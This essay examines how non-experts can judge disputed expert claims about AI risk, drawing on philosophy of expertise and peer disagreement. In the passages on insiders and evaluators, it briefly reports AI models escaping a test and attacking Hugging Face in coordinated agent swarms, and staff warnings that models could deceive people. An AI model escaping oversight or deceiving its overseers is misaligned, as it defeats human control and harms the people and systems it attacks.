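# Who counts as an expert on AI risk, and how to weigh experts who disagree

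## What expertise on AI risk consists of, and who claims it

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) does serious harm, whether through biased hiring software, automated fraud or machines that people can no longer control. Most people cannot check claims about it themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe, and well-qualified people disagree widely. Many researchers summarize their view as p(doom), their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, at the high end with 99%, and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, at the low end with effectively zero.

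Credentials do not explain the gap. LeCun shared the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* describes Hinton and Bengio as leading the warnings that LeCun has dismissed for years.

An expert is someone who knows far more than most people about the question asked and can use that knowledge to answer new questions in the same field. AI risk involves several questions, so who counts as an expert depends on which one is asked.

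### Five questions under one name

TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes two people who seem to disagree. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns against building AI far smarter than people, says that nobody knows how to build such AI safely. LeCun calls the fear of an AI takeover overblown and says the biggest danger is centralized control of AI, because people will get their information through it. Scher is worried that nobody will be able to control AI, while LeCun is worried about who will control it, and it's possible that both are right or that neither is.

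Specialists from other fields point to other dangers. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article, reports what several of them fear most. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety researcher at the AI Now Institute, named the use of AI in running nuclear systems, and complained that people discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. The biologist Steph Guerra named engineered pathogens. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expects attackers to gain a temporary edge over cyber defenders. All three named risks close to their own fields, but Bengio, whose field is machine learning, warned about the concentration of power. Economists raise different risks again. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) focuses on overvalued shares and on an investment boom, about $800 billion this year, that is large enough to endanger the wider economy.

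Most of these claims fall under one of five questions.

| Question | Knowledge it draws on |
|---|---|
| What can AI systems do now? | Machine learning, and skill in designing tests |
| What will they be able to do, and when? | Forecasting, together with machine learning and the economics of computing |
| Can people control them? | Safety research, computer security |
| How will people misuse them? | Security, biology, the study of crime and war |
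| What should society do? | Economics, law, political science, ethics |

A p(doom) figure combines several of these answers into one number. Suppose two researchers both think it 80% likely that AI will surpass people at most intellectual work this century. One gives a 50% chance that people then fail to control it and a 50% chance that such a failure ends in catastrophe, so her total is 20% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). The other gives 5% and 10%, for a total of 0.4%. Their totals differ by a factor of 50, even though they agree on how likely AI is to surpass people, the question that machine learning knowledge bears on most directly.

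No single credential covers all of AI risk, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines "expert" broadly. It is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers in rounds and can revise its views. A person could qualify for the panel of 272 with two years of professional work on AI risk or with three substantive publications, and neither criterion specifies a discipline. Of the panelists who gave an employer, 44.9% worked at universities and 4.0% (nine people) worked at the "frontier" companies that build the most capable systems. Only 46% claimed expertise in AI that pursues its own goals against human ones, which is the danger behind most high p(doom) figures.

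Each camp has tried to disqualify the other. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the claim that safety researchers who do not write code have no standing, and that only the opinions of engineers who build and test the systems count. It replies that non-coders can understand the harm a system does, and that coders have blind spots that have already allowed harm. Yampolskiy argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that most AI researchers are not safety researchers, just as someone who knows all about cement may know nothing about where to put a building's emergency exits. His point is fair, though it promotes his own specialty. Field's survey of AI researchers found some ignorance in both groups. The engineers' argument is strongest on what systems can do now, and Yampolskiy's on whether people can control future ones, but neither gives anyone special authority over what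 society should do.

### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

Someone who has never trained an AI system may still understand the subject well. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguish contributory from interactional expertise. People with contributory expertise know enough to contribute to a field's work. People with interactional expertise know enough to hold an interesting technical conversation with those who do that work, but not enough to do it themselves.

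The sociologist Harry Collins was his own first example of someone who could discuss a science with its experts without being able to practise it. He spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and in the late 1990s he noticed that he was talking physics with them as they did with one another. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) describes a heated argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, who directed the LIGO detector project, over whether the physicists understood noise in their instruments well enough to build the full-size machines. Collins could keep up his side by drawing on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist. But he could not have run the experiments or worked through the mathematics, as American Scientist points out in a review of Collins and Evans's book.

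Collins and Evans conjecture that a person with purely interactional expertise could, in principle, match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They call this conjecture bold and say it may be wrong. They also caution that such expertise decays unless its owner keeps talking to practitioners. It must decay quickly in a field that changes as fast as AI. Finally, they caution that anyone who claims this expertise needs independent grounds for the claim, such as long immersion among the people who do the work.

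Hinton is a clear case of contributory expertise in AI. His research helped to start modern deep learning, the method behind today's systems. Jess Whittlestone, whom TIME profiled in 2023 as head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is an example of interactional expertise. She studied mathematics and philosophy, took a doctorate in behavioural science, and spends much of her time advising British officials on the technical details that bear on AI policy. In policy, she has contributory expertise, while Hinton depends on conversation with others.

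Collins and Evans put little weight on formal qualifications. In their best-known case, government scientists ignored sheep farmers in Cumbria after the Chernobyl accident, although the farmers in some respects knew more than the scientists about sheep on mildly radioactive hills. By that standard, being self-taught counts neither for nor against Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. His expertise depends on whether his two decades of work on the dangers of superhuman AI taught him how such systems will behave. That is hard to establish for anyone, because nobody has built one.

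The reviewer for Physics World objected that a physicist from another specialty would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist fluent in the field's language, because the experience of doing physics carries over. Collins and Evans call this carried-over knowledge "referred expertise". They distrust it in scientists who speak far from their own field, because they argue that such scientists rely on tidied-up stories of how science works. For AI, the reviewer seems right about a narrow class of claims. A machine learning researcher from a neighbouring area can probably judge better than a policy adviser whether an experiment on a language model supports its stated conclusion. But a doctorate in machine learning is little help in judging whether a company will keep a promise once doing so becomes expensive.

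What society should do about AI is only partly a question of expertise. Collins and Evans imagine a group of London financiers buying the Cumbrian farms just before the accident and keeping the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained an owner's say in what happened to the sheep, but the farmers would still have had all the knowledge. People whose jobs or safety depend on AI have the same kind of claim to be heard as those owners, whatever they know about the technology.

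### The kinds of speaker

Technical voices and executive voices are easy to confuse. A technical voice is someone who speaks from their own research or engineering work on AI, whether at a company, a university or an institute. Someone who speaks as the leader of a company that builds or sells AI is an executive voice, whatever their scientific training.

Executives see their whole company, including its unreleased systems, finances and release schedule. They also have the most money at stake, but they don't all agree. *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, in The New York Times, presents Dario Amodei of Anthropic as an advocate of slowing down and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI firms use, as an advocate of speeding up. Both men get richer if AI sells, so their positions could not have been predicted from that financial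 interest alone.

Seniority does not guarantee close knowledge of the work either. In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), OpenAI employees say that the chief executive, Sam Altman, is not closely involved in security. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) cites an Axios report in which at least 24 sources said that researchers cannot control the most advanced models. Some added that executives were out of touch with the size of the risk. These are mostly anonymous accounts by people with grievances, but they resemble a complaint Collins heard from an expert scientist at LIGO, who said that after two years the project manager still did not really understand the detection method he was managing.

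Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, were researchers before they were chief executives, so it is harder to tell in which role they are speaking. They have what Collins and Evans call referred expertise. Collins and Evans think it is useful in a manager, because someone who has contributed to a related science knows what a contribution involves and can follow specialists better than a career administrator could. But a chief executive's statement about next year's product is still not a research finding. When Amodei speaks for Anthropic, he speaks as an executive, because his job is to represent the company's interests.

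Researchers inside the companies have the closest view. According to Frenkel and colleagues, two OpenAI employees had warned executives by email that nobody was monitoring the company's tests properly, months before its models broke out of one and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. An outsider could not have known about the lack of monitoring. But researchers on the inside also draw salaries from the firms they describe and often hold shares in them, and they can lose both by talking. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article on interviews with current and former staff, describes Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind inviting viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe that his work reduced the danger. He may well be right that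 it does, but his position also gives him a strong reason to keep believing it.

Academics can usually contradict a company without asking an employer's permission, and they have time for questions unrelated to any product. But they lack access to unreleased systems, and many depend on companies for money or for models to study. Independent evaluators, which are outside bodies that test AI systems or check company claims, have more access. For example, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, at OpenAI's invitation according to Smartmania, and reported that some 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A company may not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it, so an evaluator's independence depends on who pays it and who grants it access.

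Some forecasters claim no special knowledge of AI. Superforecasters, who are chosen for their unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments, know how often confident predictions fail and how slowly most things change. They don't see what happens inside AI laboratories, and they mainly risk their record, which would suffer if they warned of a catastrophe that never happened.

Campaigners work on both sides, with MIRI on one and Leading the Future on the other. Leading the Future is a political fund that supports candidates friendly to AI. According to TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded it with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Campaigners can spend weeks comparing what a company says with what it lobbies for. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin goes clause by clause through a draft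 federal law that he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. Under the draft, a government order to stop a dangerous system would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin wants more people to press AI companies to behave better, so he is likely to choose clauses that support his case. Campaigners also need donors and attention, which they can attract by raising alarm about AI or by promising prosperity and warning that regulators will spoil it.

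Some of the critics have little in common besides their criticism. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models, and people in her camp want attention on harms that AI already causes. Marcus (2026), in *Sam Altman says trust me*, dismisses assurances from Altman and Huang, but also criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders for ranking AI above nuclear weapons as a danger. Critics are good at noticing what a demonstration left out, but they are also known for their doubts, which makes it harder for them to say publicly that a system works.

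### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a stake in money, career, reputation or ideology that could bias what a person says or studies, even if they are honest. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) stresses that many of the effects are unconscious, and that people come up with their reasons afterwards. Sincerity is therefore poor evidence that a speaker is unbiased.

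Salary and equity are the most obvious stakes an expert can have. The Clark Center Forum notes that cynics can see why AI companies might talk up the power of their technology ahead of likely share offerings. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, in some cases before the industry existed. If so, money did not create their belief, but concern for their reputation might still sustain it, especially if they have defended it in public for fifteen years. LeCun has a reputation at stake on the opposite side and, as Alexander points out, an AI company of his own.

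Research funding influences researchers less directly. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares technology companies' part in academic debate on AI ethics with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. The comparison shows that the companies have a motive and an opportunity to influence research, but it cannot show how much any particular result has changed. The problem to look for is what *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) calls "preference bias", in which a result unduly reflects the researcher's preference for it. The paper also cites evidence in favor of industry funding, which is that academics who receive it publish more and that the money lets them take up newer questions. The need for access to models can constrain a researcher as much as a grant does, since a study of a company's system may be impossible without the company's consent.

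Safety researchers have financial ties too. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds much work on AI risk. TPR reports that its founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister. Coefficient Giving also funds the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, where Justen works, as he discloses at the top of *A guide to the AI tribes*. Field's survey suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. He discloses in the paper that a fellowship programme funded the survey and supplied most of the safety researchers in his sample.

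Ideology is the hardest stake to see, because it pays nothing and appears on no disclosure form. TPR describes effective altruists, who aim to do the most good over the long term and worry about extinction, and effective accelerationists, who hold that AI should advance as fast as possible. A person can belong to either group without being paid and still read each new result as confirmation of their views. Medical journals make authors declare who funds them, and machine learning researchers could adopt the same rule, but it would reveal only grants and shareholdings, not ideology.

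## Philosophical accounts of how a non-expert can judge experts

Someone who cannot check a claim about AI risk can either learn enough to check it or judge the people who make it. Nobody has time to master more than a few subjects, so philosophers have mostly studied the second option. They disagree about how well a non-expert can judge experts.

### Why relying on experts can be rational

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig describes things he believes without evidence of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity is correct. He struggled with first-year calculus and thinks he may never be able to follow the evidence for relativity. He argues that such beliefs are still rational, because if A has good reasons to believe something, and B has good reasons to think that A does, then B has a good reason to believe it too. Physicists depend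 on one another in the same way. His examples include a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson usually defers to the experts and does not make up her own mind. But he claims an advantage for experts only on questions that sustained inquiry can help to answer, and he says the chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. For the claim that an AI system can write working malware, that person is whoever ran the test, but for the claim that AI will cause human extinction, the chain ends with arguments and analogies, because nobody has observed the event. When even the best experts disagree, he advises the layperson to suspend belief or, if she can't, to choose on a basis that she admits is not rational.

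### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks a non-expert can sometimes judge whether to trust an expert. He imagines a man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a stranger describes the passing traffic. The man can reasonably believe the stranger until he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. He needs no knowledge of the traffic to see that the stranger is unreliable. Goldman lists five sources of evidence about rival experts: the arguments they exchange, agreement by other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track record.

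A non-expert usually cannot tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true, but she can watch how experts respond to each other. If one speaker answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman admits that a well-coached witness can look better informed than he is. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time unless the expert can debate too. Yudkowsky has argued about AI risk for two decades, so a machine learning researcher who has never considered the question may look slow against him even if she is right. A non-expert can more safely judge speakers by whether they describe each other's positions accurately, which anyone can check.

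Goldman argues that the number of experts who agree can be misleading. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his word. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to share the first expert's view when it is true than when it is false. This could be because she ran her own experiment, or because she listened to his reasons and looked hard for flaws in them. Safety researchers who learned the subject from the same few books are partly repeating one another, and so are machine learning researchers who dismiss the danger because everyone in their department does.

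Two critics think independence is more complicated than that. Levy points out that scientists have to rely on one another, and that only someone who knows a field well can tell when they do so too much. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not always true and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement should count for something, at least if the follower checked several of the leader's earlier claims before deciding to follow him. A hundred like-minded researchers therefore count for more than one opinion, but far fewer than a hundred.

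Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A university that awards a doctorate vouches that the graduate has mastered the methods and facts its staff consider fundamental. A credential is only as good as its field, and Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's finding that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone understands how to train and test AI systems, but weaker evidence that they understand the rest of AI risk, where even Turing Award winners disagree.

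The fourth source is the speakers' interests. If only one of two speakers has a reason to mislead, a listener with no other evidence should trust the other. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organizations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. It is hard to find a speaker on AI risk who has no stake. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, such as exaggerating evidence to attract funding, because outsiders then cannot find an unbiased expert in that field to ask. Safety researchers could share such a bias, since fear of AI brings them grants, and so could researchers at AI companies, since optimism about AI raises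 their companies' share prices.

According to Goldman, track record may be a non-expert's best source of evidence, although it is unclear at first how she could grade answers to questions she cannot answer herself. His solution is that hard questions often become easy later. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check by looking up. Luck is an unlikely explanation when an expert is repeatedly right about questions with thousands of possible answers, such as which medicine will cure a patient.

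Hinton has a record of this kind, because he persisted with a machine-learning method that turned out to work. But his record is in building AI, not in foreseeing what societies will do with it. Claims about what AI systems will do next year are easy to check a year later, and forecasting tournaments check many of them. No one could check a forecast of extinction after it came true. Readers can at most check the same person's shorter-range predictions and hope that the skill carries over.

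### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. In 2011 she argued that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web could assess scientific testimony, using global warming as her test case. She proposed that citizens ask whether the speakers are experts, whether they are honest, whether they respond responsibly to criticism, and whether the trustworthy ones agree.

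Anderson ranks people by expertise. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree in another subject, scientists from other fields, scientists trained in the field, and those who actively publish in it. At the top are the field's leaders, such as winners of major prizes. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. Irresponsible experts avoid peer review, refuse to share data without good reason, or announce findings to the press before their colleagues have seen them. They may also keep repeating a claim after someone has answered it. In her example, a man who denies evolution says that there are no transitional fossils, a palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. A layperson doesn't need to know any biology to see that he hasn't responded to the palaeontologist's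 evidence.

Anderson's criteria work well for global warming, where a large majority of climate scientists agree, but less well for AI risk. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all rank at the top of her hierarchy of expertise, yet they disagree. AI companies often publish results in their own reports without peer review and keep the underlying data to themselves, so a reader who applied the criteria strictly would have to distrust most of the people who have seen the most advanced systems. Anderson also advises laypeople to suspend judgment until there is a consensus. That may be sensible for a private reader, but a legislator who suspends judgment still has to vote. The test of responsiveness holds up best, since anyone can watch a recorded debate and note which objections a speaker ignored.

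Levy doubts that criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's can help people who start out trusting the wrong sources. He thinks people use them to extend the trust they already have. Climate contrarians, for instance, know that most scientists disagree with them, but attribute the consensus to groupthink. Readers can use the test of interests in a similar way on AI. Those who already trust LeCun can dismiss Anthropic's warnings as marketing, and those who trust Yudkowsky can dismiss LeCun's calm as biased by his own AI company. Levy is probably right about the subtler criteria, but a failed prediction with a specific date should count against its author with either group.

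### Experts who judge outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Nathan Ballantyne (2018) calls experts "trespassers" when they pass judgment in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills to judge well. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested such doses and found that they did not have the effects he claimed.

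Pauling crossed an obvious boundary, but Ballantyne thinks experts also trespass without noticing when they answer what he calls "hybridized" questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. One example is whether AI will cause social collapse. A machine learning pioneer may know better than anyone what the systems can do, but he has no special knowledge of how banks, armies and parliaments behave under strain, so he is trespassing if he confidently forecasts collapse. Ballantyne allows conditional claims, so the researcher could instead say that *if* sudden mass unemployment brings down governments, AI could bring some down, and leave economists and historians to judge whether unemployment has that effect.

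An economist who says that AI will never write reliable software trespasses in the other direction. She stays within her field if she accepts that AI can do the work but doubts that firms will adopt it quickly. A philosopher is also within his field when he argues that a language model does not understand what it writes, because what counts as understanding is partly a philosophical question. If he concludes that the model will therefore fail at some task, he is making a prediction about engineering, and he should give it up if the model succeeds at that task.

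Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field has no evidence or skills that bear on the question. Engineers use this defence when they call safety research mere speculation, as do safety researchers when they dismiss economics as irrelevant to superhuman machines. Ballantyne replies that it is much easier to believe a field is worthless than to know it. The second defence is that the trespasser's own field has evidence that settles the question, but then it is odd that the debate continues. The third, which he expects to hear most often, is that her skills carry over to the other field.

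Psychologists have tested whether skills carry over from one task to another. In one experiment that Ballantyne describes, schoolboys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. Those tasks were similar. Skills often fail to carry over between less similar tasks, and people can also apply a skill where it does not belong. When experimenters told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters of them gave a number. Historians' skills carried over in part. When historians interpreted documents about a battle in the American Revolution, those from other specialties did better than high-school students but worse than specialists in American history. By analogy, a machine learning researcher probably reads an economics paper better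 than most people but worse than an economist.

In the Noahpinion blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics writer Noah Smith asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The question matters for AI risk because the subject doesn't clearly belong to any one field. If everyone who lacked some of the relevant knowledge kept quiet, nobody could say anything about the whole. Ballantyne suspects that people have to trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests they do it with colleagues from the other fields. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognized, provided the trespasser has a good sense of how and to whom to defer. A fair test of the pioneer, then, is whether he has taken the work of economists and political scientists seriously before making predictions about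 their subjects.

Courts may need a stricter rule. According to *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022), a witness who merely adds that she is not speaking as an expert on some point is still trespassing. But jurors and newspaper readers can often detect trespassing from a speaker's credentials and track record.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Many statements about AI risk are closer to intuitions than to arguments. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when intuitions deserve trust. Klein had studied fire commanders who correctly sensed what was about to happen in a burning building, while Kahneman had documented the errors of confident people. They nevertheless agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the expert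 must have practiced in it for a long time with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and experienced nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition deserves trust, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds.

Questions about AI vary a great deal by this standard.

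| Question | Is the environment regular? | How soon does feedback come? |
|---|---|---|
| Will this change in training improve the model? | Fairly | Days or weeks |
| Can an attacker get around this safeguard? | Fairly | Hours or days |
| Will firms replace many of their staff with AI? | Partly | Years, with other causes mixed in |
| Will people keep control of AI far smarter than they are? | Unknown | None so far |

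An experienced researcher's hunch deserves some weight on the first two questions but little on the last, whether it is Hinton's fear or LeCun's calm. Experiments on existing systems give researchers some feedback about control, but the two camps disagree about whether the results will hold for much more capable systems. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply only to intuition, so someone who doesn't meet them may still have a good argument, which others can examine step by step.

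Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Feedback on warnings about AI can mislead in the opposite way, because if people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the person who gave it looks like an alarmist.

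### What a motive does to testimony

Probability theory shows how much a motive should matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger from AI is real, and then hears someone warn about it. How far she should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the speaker was to say this if it is true with how likely he was to say it if it is false:

P(says it | true) / P(says it | false)

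She multiplies her odds by this ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. A company founder who benefits from the attention that alarm brings might give the warning with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. The ratio is about 1.33, so her odds become 1.33 to 9, or about 13%. An engineer who gains nothing by speaking might give the warning with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. The ratio is 5, so her odds become 5 to 9, or about 36%. The engineer is more likely than the founder to keep quiet about a real danger, but is much less likely to warn of a danger that isn't real, so the engineer's warning counts for much more.

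The founder's motive makes him likely to warn even when there is no danger, which moves the ratio closer to 1. If he were equally likely to warn either way, the ratio would be exactly 1 and the reader would stay at 10%. His warning should take her below 10% only if he is more likely to warn when there is no danger. If he said nothing, she should drop to about 5%, because he stays quiet with probability 0.2 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it isn't.

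The ratio can be very high for a statement against interest, a claim that would harm the speaker if people believed it. Suppose a seller of AI chips would warn of a danger with probability 0.2 if it were real and 0.01 if it were not. The ratio is 20, and a reader who thought the danger 10% likely should move to about 69% after hearing the warning. It is often hard to tell whether a statement would harm the speaker, because a chief executive's warning might put customers off or might advertise how powerful the product is.

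By the same arithmetic, a follower's agreement adds no evidence. Suppose a colleague of the engineer later gives the same warning. If the colleague reached it independently and also has a ratio of 5, the reader should move from 36% to about 74%. If the colleague would have repeated the engineer's view whether or not it was true, the reader should stay at 36%.

Hardwig defends some objections to a speaker's motives, although such objections have a bad reputation in logic. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is lying, covering for colleagues or protecting an interest. He thinks these objections matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument itself. It is a fallacy to conclude that a claim is false because the speaker profits from it, or to use the speaker's motive to avoid an argument one could check. If outsiders repeat a company's published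 test and get the same result, the chief executive's shares are no longer a reason to doubt that result.

The method's weakness is that the reader has to supply the probabilities herself, and if she dislikes the speaker she will probably choose unflattering ones. She can look for evidence about the probabilities, such as Alexander's observation that several company leaders gave their warnings before they had companies. She can also check whether other people with the same stake say the same thing. Amodei and Huang share a stake but say different things.

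### The dispute over credentials

Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) argues against automatic deference to people with credentials. He claims that institutions get things right when someone gains by correcting their mistakes, as traders do in a stock market, and can stay wrong for years when nobody does. His main example is the Bank of Japan. From reading economists' blogs, he had concluded that the bank was creating too little money, at enormous cost to the country, although its governors were far better qualified than he was. The governors did not suffer personally when the economy did badly, and no outsider could make money by correcting them. In 2013 new leaders at the bank changed course, growth picked up, and Yudkowsky counted this as a success for his method. But growth has many causes, and he chose the example himself, so it is weak evidence of how often such judgments succeed.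 He was also siding with some experts against others, which is easier than reaching a better judgment than all of them.

Other critics doubt experts or their consensus because of bias. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. An article in Skeptic describes fields where scientists check one another's work selectively, depending on whether they like the conclusions. A careful outsider who looked at the evidence in such a field would be unsure at best, however firm the consensus. Mizrahi's argument is a reason to discount anyone's guess about AI in 2050, but a much weaker reason to doubt a researcher's report of what a system did in a test last week.

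The usual reply is that people overrate their ability to spot the exceptions. Ballantyne draws on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject tend not to realize how little they know, because they would need the missing knowledge to notice their mistakes. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning report that a dismissive view of scientists was overwhelmingly predominant among people who lacked basic knowledge of the scientific method, while people who knew the method well were more trusting. Part of the Dunning–Kruger effect may be a statistical artefact, since the lowest scorers on any imperfect test include some people who were just unlucky. Even so, Yudkowsky's readers face a real problem, because a crank and a correct dissenter can both give a fluent account of why the institutions have failed, and both feel they have seen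 through the experts.

A track record could help to tell them apart, and the two sides disagree less about this than they seem to. Yudkowsky urges his readers to place bets and admit when they are wrong. Ballantyne compares a trespasser to a classical pianist who claims he can also play jazz, and says he should sit down and play. A reader who believes she can spot the exceptions could write down each case in which she sides against the credentialed experts, with a date by which events should show who was right. She would have a useful record on what AI systems can do within a year or two, but she may never have one on whether AI will end in catastrophe, so she should be least confident of having spotted an exception there.

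## Arguments and formulas for weighing experts who disagree

Tests of credentials, motives and track record rule out some speakers on AI risk, but Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all pass most of them. A reader may therefore trust several people who contradict one another. Philosophers have debated how far such people should move towards each other's views, and statisticians have worked out how much evidence a group of opinions provides and how to combine them.

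### Splitting the difference

Philosophers call two people "epistemic peers" on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines splitting a restaurant bill with friends. He does the sum in his head and gets $43 each, while a friend who has been right as often as he has gets $45. He thinks he should now be about equally confident in the two answers. He reaches a similar verdict about two weather forecasters with equal records who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%. Beforehand, each would have said that if they disagreed, both were equally likely to have made the mistake. Each also knew she would find her own reasoning convincing, so finding it convincing now is no reason to favour it.

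In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) defends the "equal weight view", that a person should give a peer's opinion the same weight as her own. He imagines two friends who are equally good at judging horse races and often disagree about which horse won. If one of them were entitled to be 70% sure that she was right each time, then after enough disagreements she could conclude that she was the better judge without having checked any of the results. Elga calls that absurd.

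Even a peer's answer can be too implausible to take seriously. If Christensen's friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen could have dismissed it, because checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. But he can't dismiss $45 merely because he got $43. Similarly, a safety researcher can't dismiss a colleague's p(doom) of 1% merely because her own is 20%. She needs a reason that doesn't depend on her argument for 20%, such as evidence that the colleague answered in a hurry.

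### Kelly's objection

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have compared opinions. Suppose one peer correctly judges that the evidence makes a claim 20% likely, while the other misreads it and says 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, although only one of them made a mistake. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 30%, but the peers say 70% and 90%. The equal weight view implies that 80% becomes a reasonable opinion once they both move to it.

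Kelly prefers a "total evidence view", on which the reasonable opinion depends on both the original evidence and how peers judge it. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof, shows it to her colleagues one at a time and hears from each that it is flawed. She should lose some confidence even though they are wrong, because she knows that she can make mistakes. On the horse races, Kelly agrees with Elga that nobody should favour her own opinion in every dispute. He claims only that whoever has judged the evidence correctly may sometimes change her opinion less.

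Kelly's view is the more plausible account of what is reasonable, but it is hard to follow because someone who has misread the evidence can feel just as sure as someone who has read it correctly. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that philosophers disagree about the equal weight view, so anyone who accepts it has to become less confident in it.

The two views give a complete outsider the same advice. Kelly accepts that someone who knows only what a group of peers think about a question should weigh their opinions equally. His view gives different advice once she can check something herself. If a sceptic's case depends on AI being unable to do some task, and she watches a system do it, she should count that against the case, however good the sceptic's general record is.

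### Whether AI experts are peers

The equal weight view seems to require people to suspend judgment on everything controversial. Elga replies that people rarely count their opponents as peers on such subjects. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about most related questions, such as whether human beings have souls. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, these other disagreements give her grounds to think that Beth will probably get it wrong. Two friends can disagree about a multiplication problem, by contrast, without disagreeing about anything else. The subtitle of *Disagreement* (2012), "A Good Peer Is Hard to Find", likewise suggests that peers are scarcer than the simple examples imply.

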